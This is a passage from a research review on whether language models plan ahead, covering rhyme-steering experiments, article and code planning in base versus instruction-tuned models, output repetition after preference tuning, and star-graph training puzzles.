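*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a similar negative result for small base models. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The second line of the couplet switched to that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two states did differ, so the line break contained some trace of the preceding word, but the model did not detectably use it to choose the rhyme.

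Jacopin also injected features for particular words at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had done. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line 703 times, but the rhyme was almost unaffected. The injection was therefore probably not too weak. In these models, the line break seems to affect little beyond the choice of the next word.

A model that doesn't store its plan at the line break might still plan by reading the rhyme from the first line's last word at every step of the second line and adjusting its wording to fit. To test for this, researchers need to look at the words between the line break and the final rhyme.

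### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first tested planning over a much shorter distance. They gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to take account of the noun that comes next. Their definition of planning requires a representation of "accountant" that causes the model to write both "an" and, later, "accountant". A model that represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas" might not meet this definition, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

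The test contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All the models usually got "a" right, but "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose "an" correctly some of the time, and only models with at least 14 billion parameters did so more than 80 percent of the time.

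Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the coming noun. When they turned these features off in cases the model had got right, it became less likely to output "an". When they amplified them fivefold in cases the model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These medium-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism but often activate it too weakly. Changing the features made almost no difference when the right article was "a", which the models may output by default.

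One objection is that a model might store "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer it with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to subtract to get the number. The number determines the verb, but "is" and "1" hardly form a fixed phrase. The smallest models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result soon enough to choose the right verb.

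Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The model normally answered a question about lost keys with "there are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When they put "is" into the text instead of steering, it never wrote "1", so steering must have affected the number more directly than by changing the verb. This example was unusually successful, as steering rarely changed the number across their test questions.

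Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models, they found little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that detect the end of a line of verse became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it needed to rhyme from there.

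To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and kept steering, the models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the rewritten one, so the new words were no better at leading to it. They conclude that the models planned forward but showed little backward planning.

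The researchers did find some preparation over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence adapted to fit it.

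### Why the two couplet experiments disagree

Maar and colleagues found backward planning in all their models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in models from one of the same families. Their tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and stop steering, so only the words of the second line can suggest the rhyme, and they count any above-chance tendency towards that rhyme as success. Hanna and Ameisen compare the rewritten line with the original while still steering the model towards the new rhyme. This steering could easily hide a slight advantage from the rewritten line's wording, because the model may reach the rhyme from either line.

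Suppose the words "bathed in golden" raise the chance of an "-ight" ending from 5 to 15 percent when the model sees nothing else. Regeneration would detect the increase. But if steering alone already produced the rhyme 40 percent of the time, the same words might add little, and Hanna and Ameisen's test could miss their effect. Their test is better suited to checking whether the new wording makes the model much more likely to produce the rhyme.

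Regeneration can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. Words that rhyme sometimes share a topic, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. Steering towards "-ight" might therefore move a line towards the subject of light, making an "-ight" word a likely ending even if the model had not prepared a rhyme. A model could also extend its line until a rhyming word fit, without having planned the ending from the beginning. If researchers then removed that word, the rest of the line would still make it a likely ending.

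The steering methods also differ. Maar and colleagues add the average difference between the two sets of lines, which can include anything that distinguishes them. Hanna and Ameisen change only features that meet their criteria for representing a sound, and they say these criteria miss a fair number of relevant features. Their result may be weaker partly because their intervention was incomplete.

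There is good evidence that open models do some backward planning, but it mostly concerns the last few words. The couplet from Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest example of a specific word shaping most of a line. Nainani and colleagues found no evidence of planning when the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B completed the same couplet. Claude may differ because of its size, but its training data and post-training were also different. Lindsey and colleagues also selected the Claude example because their method worked on it.

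### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

In general, Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and that larger models rhymed better than smaller ones. The measures based on token probabilities mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was the base versions of Gemma 2, where steering changed the distribution unusually often but the other measures did not rise to match. Model family could matter more than size. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models and slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. Maar and colleagues infer that typical post-training may boost planning.

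Better rhyming alone could produce part of this difference. Suppose a base model rhymes in 40 percent of couplets and its instruction-tuned version in 80 percent, and both models restore the rhyme in half of their rhyming lines when they regenerate the last word. Ignoring chance successes, the regeneration rate would be 20 percent for the base model and 40 percent for the instruction-tuned model. This measure of planning would double even though both models' rhyming lines set up their endings equally well.

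Maar and colleagues report that all their metrics correlate with rhyming ability. When they kept only cases where the model rhymed reliably, the correlations weakened, especially for measures of how early in the line steering took effect. Researchers could separate planning from rhyming by comparing base and instruction-tuned models on couplets where both rhyme. But if the tuned model rhymes more often because it plans better, looking only at successful rhymes would hide some of the improvement.

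Base models may also fail to rhyme because they don't treat the prompt as a request for verse. Jacopin reports that base models never rhymed on bare prompts but rhymed 78 percent of the time when the prompt began with suitable verse. Maar and colleagues put only the words "A rhyming couplet:" before each first line. Instruction tuning may have taught models to respond to that cue, while the ability to find and prepare a rhyme came from pre-training.

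Jacopin also questions comparisons between models, because Maar and colleagues use one multiplier for every steering vector even though the vectors' lengths vary greatly. He measured a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier can disturb one model much more than another. This affects the steered scores but not the regeneration rates of ordinary lines, which were above chance in every base model.

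Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This points more directly to pre-training, because the unusual mechanism in these two models evidently does not depend on post-training, although post-training might strengthen it.

Outside poetry, Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to simple questions, such as whether an animal was "an elephant" or "a whale", and the article changed to match the noun. Steering had more effect in the instruction-tuned models when either noun could answer the question, but the difference was much less clear when the question strongly suggested one noun.

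Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on two of their tasks. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". The instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is" when the answer to a subtraction was 1, even though the base models could do the arithmetic. They attribute this to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves mathematics, a focus of instruction tuning. If post-training had improved planning in general, the tuned models should have done better on both tasks.

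Nor did all the instruction-tuned models have RL. Their developers' published accounts describe quite different recipes:

| Models | Main post-training | RL? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Full recipe unpublished | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | Imitation, then RL from human feedback | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Imitation of a larger model, then RL with several kinds of reward | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Imitation and DPO | No |
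| Qwen3 up to 14B | Training to match larger Qwen3 models | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Imitation, then RL on reasoning and general tasks | Yes |

Ma and Rui do not state whether they used base or instruction-tuned versions, so it is unclear which row of the table their results belong in. In Maar and colleagues' study, "instruction-tuned" covers three different treatments, as the table shows. They report that rhyming generally improves after instruction tuning, not only in the Gemma models, so RL is probably not necessary for the improvement. However, the smaller Qwen3 models could have acquired some effects of RL by learning from larger models trained with it.

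Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model with RL on its own output may increase the pressure to plan, but the models in which they found features for the word "accountant" had not themselves been trained with RL.

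## Short programs: the same model before and after instruction tuning

Short programs are a useful test of planning because their early symbols often depend on what comes later, and running them shows whether they work. Nainani and colleagues used them to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. They expected post-training to strengthen planning because instruction tuning and RL introduce goals that span many steps.

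### How the test identifies a plan

The researchers examined the model's internal computation with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks similar to the transcoders used on the couplets. The autoencoders had about 16,000 features for each layer.

A feature counts as part of a plan if it meets two criteria. First, one of the ten tokens it promotes most must be a token the model will write later. Second, subtracting the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later token, and remove the later token. A feature that matters only immediately before the later token counts as improvisation.

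With 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, a single prompt would require over 40 million tests. The researchers therefore narrow the search in steps:

1. For each token the model writes, they find a smaller set of features that recovers at least 60 percent of the original prediction when they switch off the rest. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. They keep the features that promote a later token, and group those that promote the same one at the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
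3. They subtract each group at several strengths and check for the three changes.
4. When a group passes, they work backwards to find the earliest position where subtraction still removes the later token.
5. They test the remaining features immediately before the later token to identify improvisation.

One program had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The tuned model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, in which the "1" selects the second item of each pair, because Python counts from 0. The comma after "marks" is only needed if a sorting rule follows. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead, which sorts the list by subject. The model had written the comma partly because of the "1" eight tokens later, much as Qwen3 wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming.

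### The tetrahedral number

A tetrahedral number is the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base. The nth one is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The tuned model handled the simplest cases, then wrote this formula. Just before it wrote the opening bracket, features for the "2" in "n + 2" were already active. Suppressing these features made the model write a program that adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number instead.

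The base model also had features for "2", but it had features for a minus sign as well, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They describe the base model as having two competing plans, and say instruction tuning kept the right one.

| Version | Suppressed features | What the model wrote | Result for n = 5 |
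|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | None | n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 | 35 |
| Tuned | "2" | Previous number + 1 | 5 |
| Base | None | 1 + 2(n − 1) | 9 |
| Base | "−" | n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 | 35 |

In the last row, the two formulas already differ in their first term, so the minus-sign features influenced the base model's choice well before it reached the minus sign. Only forbidding the model to write a minus sign would not have changed the first term.

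It is less clear that the features for "2" represent the correct formula. The wrong formula also contains a "2", so a feature that merely promotes this token does not distinguish between them. (The paper's appendix gives the suppressed token as "1", probably by mistake, since the altered program still contains two of them.)

The plan's supposed starting point is a more serious problem. Nainani and colleagues trace the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". Hidden states draw only on the current and earlier tokens, so the state at "find" can't depend on the words "nth tetrahedral number" that follow it. The feature at "find" therefore can't be part of a plan for the formula, though features for "2" at later positions may well be.

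The three changes are also less independent than they look. Once the model has replaced an opening bracket with the start of a function's name, the rest of the line will almost certainly change too, and the "2" may disappear simply because the new code doesn't require it. Suppression therefore shows that a feature affected the model's choice at a point where the program could continue in different ways, but not that it did so because of the later token.

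As a check, Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed randomly chosen features in Qwen3, which only occasionally did harm. They also tested whether the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly. When they amplified it but held the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it had passed through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". Similar checks on the programs would help to separate features that prepare for a later token from features that happen to promote both that token and an earlier one.

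### Planning on some tasks, improvising on others

The tuned model completed the "grab it" couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers examined every prediction in the line and found no feature that met both criteria. Some features that contributed to "habit" responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself had an effect only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised, combining cues from sound and theme at the end of the line, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme.

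This conflicts somewhat with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found at least weak backward planning in every model they tested, including the Gemma 2 family. One reason may be that Nainani and colleagues require a feature for a particular token, so a model that prepared only the sound of a rhyme would fail their test even if that sound had shaped the line. They also report on a single couplet, and a model could easily plan in some couplets and not others.

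The model did vary in this way on programs, planning for some, improvising for others, and sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it did which. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, starting with common tasks where planning reduces the training loss most, rather than acquiring a general planning ability. That would fit the variation seen here.

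### What the base model could solve

The programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks with tests. The tuned model solved 120 of them, and the researchers analysed the first 60. They could classify 24, and then gave these to the base model:

| Tuned model's method | Tasks | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
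| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The base model failed six of the 13 tasks, and the tuned model had planned on all six. If the failures were unrelated to whether the tuned model planned, the chance of this would be about 1 in 78, so the link is probably real. With only 13 tasks, the base model's success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 77 percent.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for plans in the base model on the 13 planning tasks. They report finding them "in many cases" but give no number. They conclude that instruction tuning is probably not the source of planning, and that it helps the model select the right tokens to aim for.

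A few sound examples are enough to support the claim that a base model can plan, and the minus sign in the tetrahedral program is a fairly good one. To support the further claim that tuning mainly improves the choice among existing plans, the researchers would need to know how often each kind of failure occurs, but they illustrate two kinds with one program each.

The second program supports the conclusion less clearly than the first. The task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model sorted the digits and joined them in descending order. A feature for "sort" was active just before it wrote `digits.sort()`, and suppressing this feature made the model return the largest single digit instead. The base model made the same mistake without any suppression. It had features for "max", but the researchers found no competing plan to sort. On this task, the tuned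 model had a plan that the base model apparently lacked, even if the base model could plan in general.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation for the results in the table. Programs that need planning may also be longer or involve less familiar formulas, so a model that is worse at programming would fail more of them even if it planned equally well. Comparing planning and improvisation tasks of equal difficulty would help rule this out.

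### Tasks chosen by the tuned model's successes

The tuned model's perfect scores are uninformative because the researchers included only tasks it had solved. The base model could at best match it. The experiment would have missed any tasks that the base model solves and the tuned model fails, and some of those might involve planning.

There may be many such tasks. The base model scored 30.2 percent on MBPP with three examples in the prompt, according to Google's technical report on these models, *Gemma 2* (2024). The tuned model solved only 12 percent of the tasks in the planning experiment. The prompts and scoring differ too much to show that the base model is the better programmer, but the filter could have excluded many of the tasks it can solve.

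The researchers also had to leave out the 36 tasks they couldn't classify, because suppression does not always give a clear result. In one program, the suppressed token "for" already appeared in an earlier line of the code, and in another, suppression made the model write line after line of quotation marks. Excluding unclear cases is reasonable, but these 36 tasks are 60 percent of the sample, and plans may be more or less common among them than in the rest.

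### A dictionary learned from the base model

The researchers applied autoencoders trained on the base model to both versions. If instruction tuning had created a new feature for planning, these autoencoders would not include it. The method is therefore better at finding features that both models share, which favours the conclusion that tuning refines what is already there. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge the possible mismatch but cite earlier work in which such autoencoders usually transferred well between base and tuned models.

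Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features specific to the tuned version of this model. They trained a single dictionary on the middle layer of both versions. An earlier form of the method had exaggerated the differences by labelling many shared features as unique to the tuned model. With an improved form, they still found features that only the tuned model used. Some responded to false statements by the user, and others to harmful requests or questions about the model's own experiences.

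Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features most specific to the tuned model and added the more specific half to the base model's hidden states. This closed about half of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, while adding the less specific half closed only 6 percent of it. A dictionary learned from the base model could therefore miss important features. But the features they describe concern conversation, not programming, and about 40 percent of those unique to the tuned model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The method also can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text.

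### Where RL came into Gemma 2's training

According to *Gemma 2*, Google began post-training by teaching the model to imitate example answers, most of them written by a larger "teacher" model. Google also trained the smaller model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the smaller model had written. This gives a model practice on its own output without any reward. Such practice is one of the supposed advantages of RL.

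RL from human feedback came next. Its reward model was about ten times the size of the model being trained and was geared towards conversation, especially over several turns. Google then averaged the weights of models from different training runs. The better programs could have come from any of these steps. Copying a larger model's code seems at least as likely to be the cause as a reward for good conversation.

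Google trained the 2B base model to match the probabilities of a larger teacher model instead of the single token that came next in the text. After "sorted(marks", for instance, ordinary pre-training rewards only the symbol that follows, whereas the teacher gives probabilities for both the comma and the bracket. If the teacher plans, its probabilities already reflect what is likely to come later, and the smaller model can learn from them. The base model's plans are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary next-token prediction would have produced.

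### Larger models and other kinds of RL

Hanna and Ameisen found failures in larger models that resemble the base model's. When Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active features for the upcoming noun than when they correctly chose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many such features active in both cases. A model can therefore fail either because its plan is too weak or because it follows the wrong one. However, all the models in that analysis were instruction-tuned, and the study compared them with base versions only on the words they chose.

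Research on RL gives some support to the idea that it mainly strengthens what a model can already do. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much probability a base model assigned to reasoning written before and after further training. RL left this probability largely unchanged, while imitation lowered it markedly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that RL succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired behavior enough probability. A reward for passing tests might reinforce behavior like the base model's correct tetrahedral formula, which appeared once the minus-sign features were gone. But these papers concern what models write, and a model could write correct programs more often after RL without planning them any differently.

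Researchers could test whether RL changes hidden planning by applying the two criteria to checkpoints from immediately before and after RL, using tasks that either checkpoint solves and a dictionary trained on both. The published Olmo 3 checkpoints would make this possible. Ma and Rui propose testing activation patching on code completion next. Activation patching needs no dictionary, so it would avoid the bias towards features of the base model.

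## Repeated answers: the common skeleton in models tuned on human preferences

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made one of the earliest direct claims that models tuned on human preferences "think ahead". Their main evidence was that such a model gives much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. They studied the models' outputs and used probes to read their hidden states, but did not change those states.

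### One hundred answers to the same prompt

Li and colleagues compared Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, with its tuned counterpart, Llama 2-Chat, using the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of each. They drew 100 responses from every model to each of 80 short prompts, such as a question about the main differences between Python and JavaScript.

Tuned models usually write less varied text, so the researchers first adjusted the sampling to make the two kinds of model about equally varied. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number, p, and set p to 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones. With these settings, 40 percent of the four-token sequences from the smaller base model were distinct, compared with 45 percent from its tuned version.

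The tuned models still reused long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60 of the 100 responses, almost twice as many as for the base models. About a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

To check whether the repeated passages came in the same order, the researchers aligned the responses with a program that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in the alignment in at least 20 percent of the responses. The tuned models' responses shared several such spans, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base models' responses had no such skeleton. Responses overlapped most near the beginning and end.

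### Confident about its own text, worse at other people's

When a tuned model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the tuned models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'.

Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) with their tuned versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with assistants. The tuned versions were worse at predicting the text in all nine, even after further training on each collection. Tuning also changed the order of the probabilities, not only their sizes. When the task was to guess the last word of a story passage, the smaller Llama 2 ranked an average of 7.6 wrong guesses above the right one before tuning and 10.0 after it.

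The most direct evidence about planning came from probes. The researchers trained them on the 28th of the smaller Llama 2's 32 layers to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate on the tuned model than on the base model, with each probe predicting its own model's text.

### Why an agent might make itself predictable

Li and colleagues explain all of this as one strategy. To write several hundred tokens towards a goal, a model has to choose early tokens that suit the later ones. But it also samples those later tokens, and one unlikely choice can take the text in a direction the model hadn't prepared for. Planning only helps if the model can predict some of what it will write. In their account, the anchor spans are familiar passages that the model can reliably reach and therefore prepare for.

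RL could encourage this repetition. Training starts from a base model whose continuations vary enormously, and only some earn a high reward, so repeating passages that have already earned one is safer than exploring. The researchers think a model of fixed capacity can't avoid some trade-off between predicting text and acting, because a good predictor has to preserve uncertainty about what people might write, while an agent has to reduce uncertainty about what it will do.

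This is a plausible reason for a planner to be predictable, but the experiments rely on the reverse inference, from predictability to planning, which is much weaker.

### A model that counts in twos

If a model always answered 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on by adding 2 to the last number, its hundred responses would align perfectly, and it would give each next number a probability close to 1. A probe on the hidden state at "4" could predict the number three places later without error by learning that 4 goes with 10, even though the model would not compute the 10 until it had written the 8.

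Prose can behave in a similar way. A tuned model may give high probability to certain phrases after others, and this could lead it to produce the same passages every time without planning them in advance.

Li and colleagues partly accept this. They write that tuned models can predict their own future text more easily because they generate more predictable text. They also tested how well probes on each model's hidden states predicted the other model's text. The base model's hidden states predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's hidden states predicted the base model's. They take this to mean that tuning confines a model to part of what it could already write. The result also suggests that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the text it has to predict.

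Text can become more predictable even when there is nothing to plan. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. In both base and tuned models, it tended to fall as a response went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the start of a response with random tokens made it jump, but it fell again as the model continued. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a study of written reasoning, found that probes could predict distant tokens only on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, as counting does.

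### What the diversity controls rule out

Li and colleagues matched the variety of the responses, which ruled out one simple explanation, that the tuned models repeat long passages only because their text is less varied overall. But the matched texts were still not equally predictable. Suppose one model's responses are each half boilerplate and half new text, while another model's are moderately repetitive throughout. Both could have the same share of distinct sequences, but a probe would do very well on the boilerplate. The tuned responses resemble the first case, because most of their variety falls between long, predictable spans.

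A second check compared the models' confidence. Even when the larger base model always wrote its most likely token, it was less confident than the tuned model was on text about as varied as the base model's usual output. Sampling settings are unlikely to explain the difference, but strong habits still could. The researchers report no similar matching for the probes. A fairer test would compare the two models on the same text, at positions where the later token is equally hard to guess from the words so far. Even then, success would show only what Ma and Rui cautiously call a "planning-compatible" representation.

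Activation patching, as in the couplet experiments, would provide a causal test. Researchers could replace the hidden states at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that leads to a different skeleton, then check whether the later passages and the text leading up to them change to match that skeleton.

A simpler check would be to edit a response halfway through by inserting a paragraph that breaks the usual order. A model following local habits should continue from the inserted paragraph, just as the counting model would go from an inserted 20 to 22. A model with an outline might return to the passage it had missed, although it could also do this by using the prompt again.

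### Which of the tuned models had RL

Li and colleagues call all their tuned models "RLHF" models, but only Llama 2-Chat had RL. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, most rounds of preference training used rejection sampling. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and Meta trained the models to imitate that answer. The last round added RL with PPO. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, another tuned version of Llama 2 in the comparison. One version of Tülu 2 was trained by imitation alone, and another had DPO added. *OLMo* (2024) also describes imitation followed by DPO.

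The models without RL were also worse at predicting ordinary text, so this decline can happen without RL. The skeletons the researchers show come from Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with RL. But they compared only the base model with the finished one, so the skeletons could have come from imitation, rejection sampling or PPO.

*Llama 2* also reports that the third round of preference training left the model worse at composing rhyming lines than earlier versions. That round had used only the best answers from the previous version, and Meta got better results by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds. Choosing whole responses by score evidently does not guarantee better rhymes.

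### Where in training the variety disappears

Researchers can now follow the loss of variety from stage to stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. They left any written reasoning out of the comparison. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

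| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Imitation removed the most variety. It removed more from the Think version than from the Instruct version. The Think version learned its reasoning from only two teacher models, while the Instruct version continued from the same checkpoint with answers from a wider range of sources. RL applied directly to the base model removed very little.

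That last result is somewhat surprising, because RL-Zero had no KL penalty. Such a penalty resists the pull towards a single outcome, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to maximising average reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling in planning tasks without the penalty.

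The RL-Zero models may have changed less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93 percent for the Think version. RL can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers when it strongly favours one kind of answer. On GSM8K, the RL stage of the Instruct version removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity. Some of the loss is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers.

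Olmo 3's RL mostly rewarded checkable answers, so it is not a close match for Llama 2-Chat. Yang and colleagues studied a more similar case, a set of open checkpoints tuned on preferences with either DPO or PPO. When the models wrote stories, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. RL with PPO therefore narrowed the text no more than DPO did, and much less than supervised fine-tuning had.

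Imitation is not the main cause in every model. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Yang and colleagues found a larger drop from DPO than from imitation. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) identifies DPO as the main cause in Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5 to 4.0 percent with DPO. But the average number of groups fell about as much with imitation (from 9.3 to 8.6) as with DPO (from 8.6 to 8.0), so the evidence that DPO is the main cause is modest.

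### Preferences the base model already had

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked whether imitation creates repeated answers or brings out tendencies from pre-training. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, different responses to one prompt already read like paraphrases of each other after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and RL made them only slightly more alike. West also co-wrote *Predicting vs. Acting*.

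Fortier and colleagues then trained a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they later tested. The model still developed favourite comparisons for most of those topics. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the comparison, and called time a river in 48 percent of its metaphors. They conclude that imitation can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible example were enough to teach it to the model.

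*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found much the same when models had to make random choices. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models to a distribution that the base model could already produce with the right prompt, and preference tuning mostly adjusted the probabilities within it.

### Repetition in current models

Models released in 2026 still repeat themselves. In an experiment in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), half of the 20,000 generated stories contained a lighthouse, including one by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers. Asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95 percent of the time, whereas 31 percent of people in an earlier study named it first. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the most popular one among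 the 105 models was 23 percent in the base model, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 58 percent after DPO and 57 percent after RL.

Many measures of similarity can give high scores to responses with different ideas because they answer the same prompt. Exact matching of single words avoids this problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models converge on the same ideas, based partly on similarity scores for their responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs with different ideas also passed the earlier paper's threshold for high similarity. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for the shared prompt. The problem matters less when researchers compare training stages on the same prompts, as Fortier and colleagues did.

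The closest recent match to the skeletons is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that each of 18 models had its own habitual ways to open and close a response. This fits the high overlap at both ends of Llama 2-Chat's responses. In five model families, responses from a single model became more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21. In the two training pipelines examined, these habits first appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers did not align long passages in order, so their results are more direct evidence for the repetition than for the skeleton.

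Further training can also make answers more varied. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a base. The earlier model, V3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which had more general training and a new RL recipe, did so in only 7.

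## Graphs, parity and Sokoban: what reward teaches small networks

Researchers can't easily tell which stage of a large model's training produced an ability, and writing a couplet or a story doesn't always require planning. They avoid both problems by training small networks on puzzles. They can choose a puzzle where looking ahead helps and change one part of the training at a time.

### The first step of a star-shaped graph

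Bachmann and Nagarajan built their main experiment on a star graph, in which several arms leave a start node and only one reaches the goal. The prompt names the start and the goal and lists the graph's connections in random order. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 66, and the arms are 7→12→31→40 and 7→58→9→66. The numbers are only labels that change from graph to graph, so the model needs a general method.

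The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. Only 9 leads to 66, and only 58 leads to 9, so the path must begin with 58. A model that writes the path forwards has to work this out before it writes the first step.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid most of this work. During training, the input always contains the correct path so far:

| Path so far | Node to predict | Connections that leave the last node |
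|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58 | 7→12 and 7→58 |
| 7, 58 | 9 | 58→9 |
| 7, 58, 9 | 66 | 9→66 |

To predict 9 or 66, the model only has to find the one connection that leaves the previous node, and it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The shortcut doesn't work for 58, because two connections leave 7.

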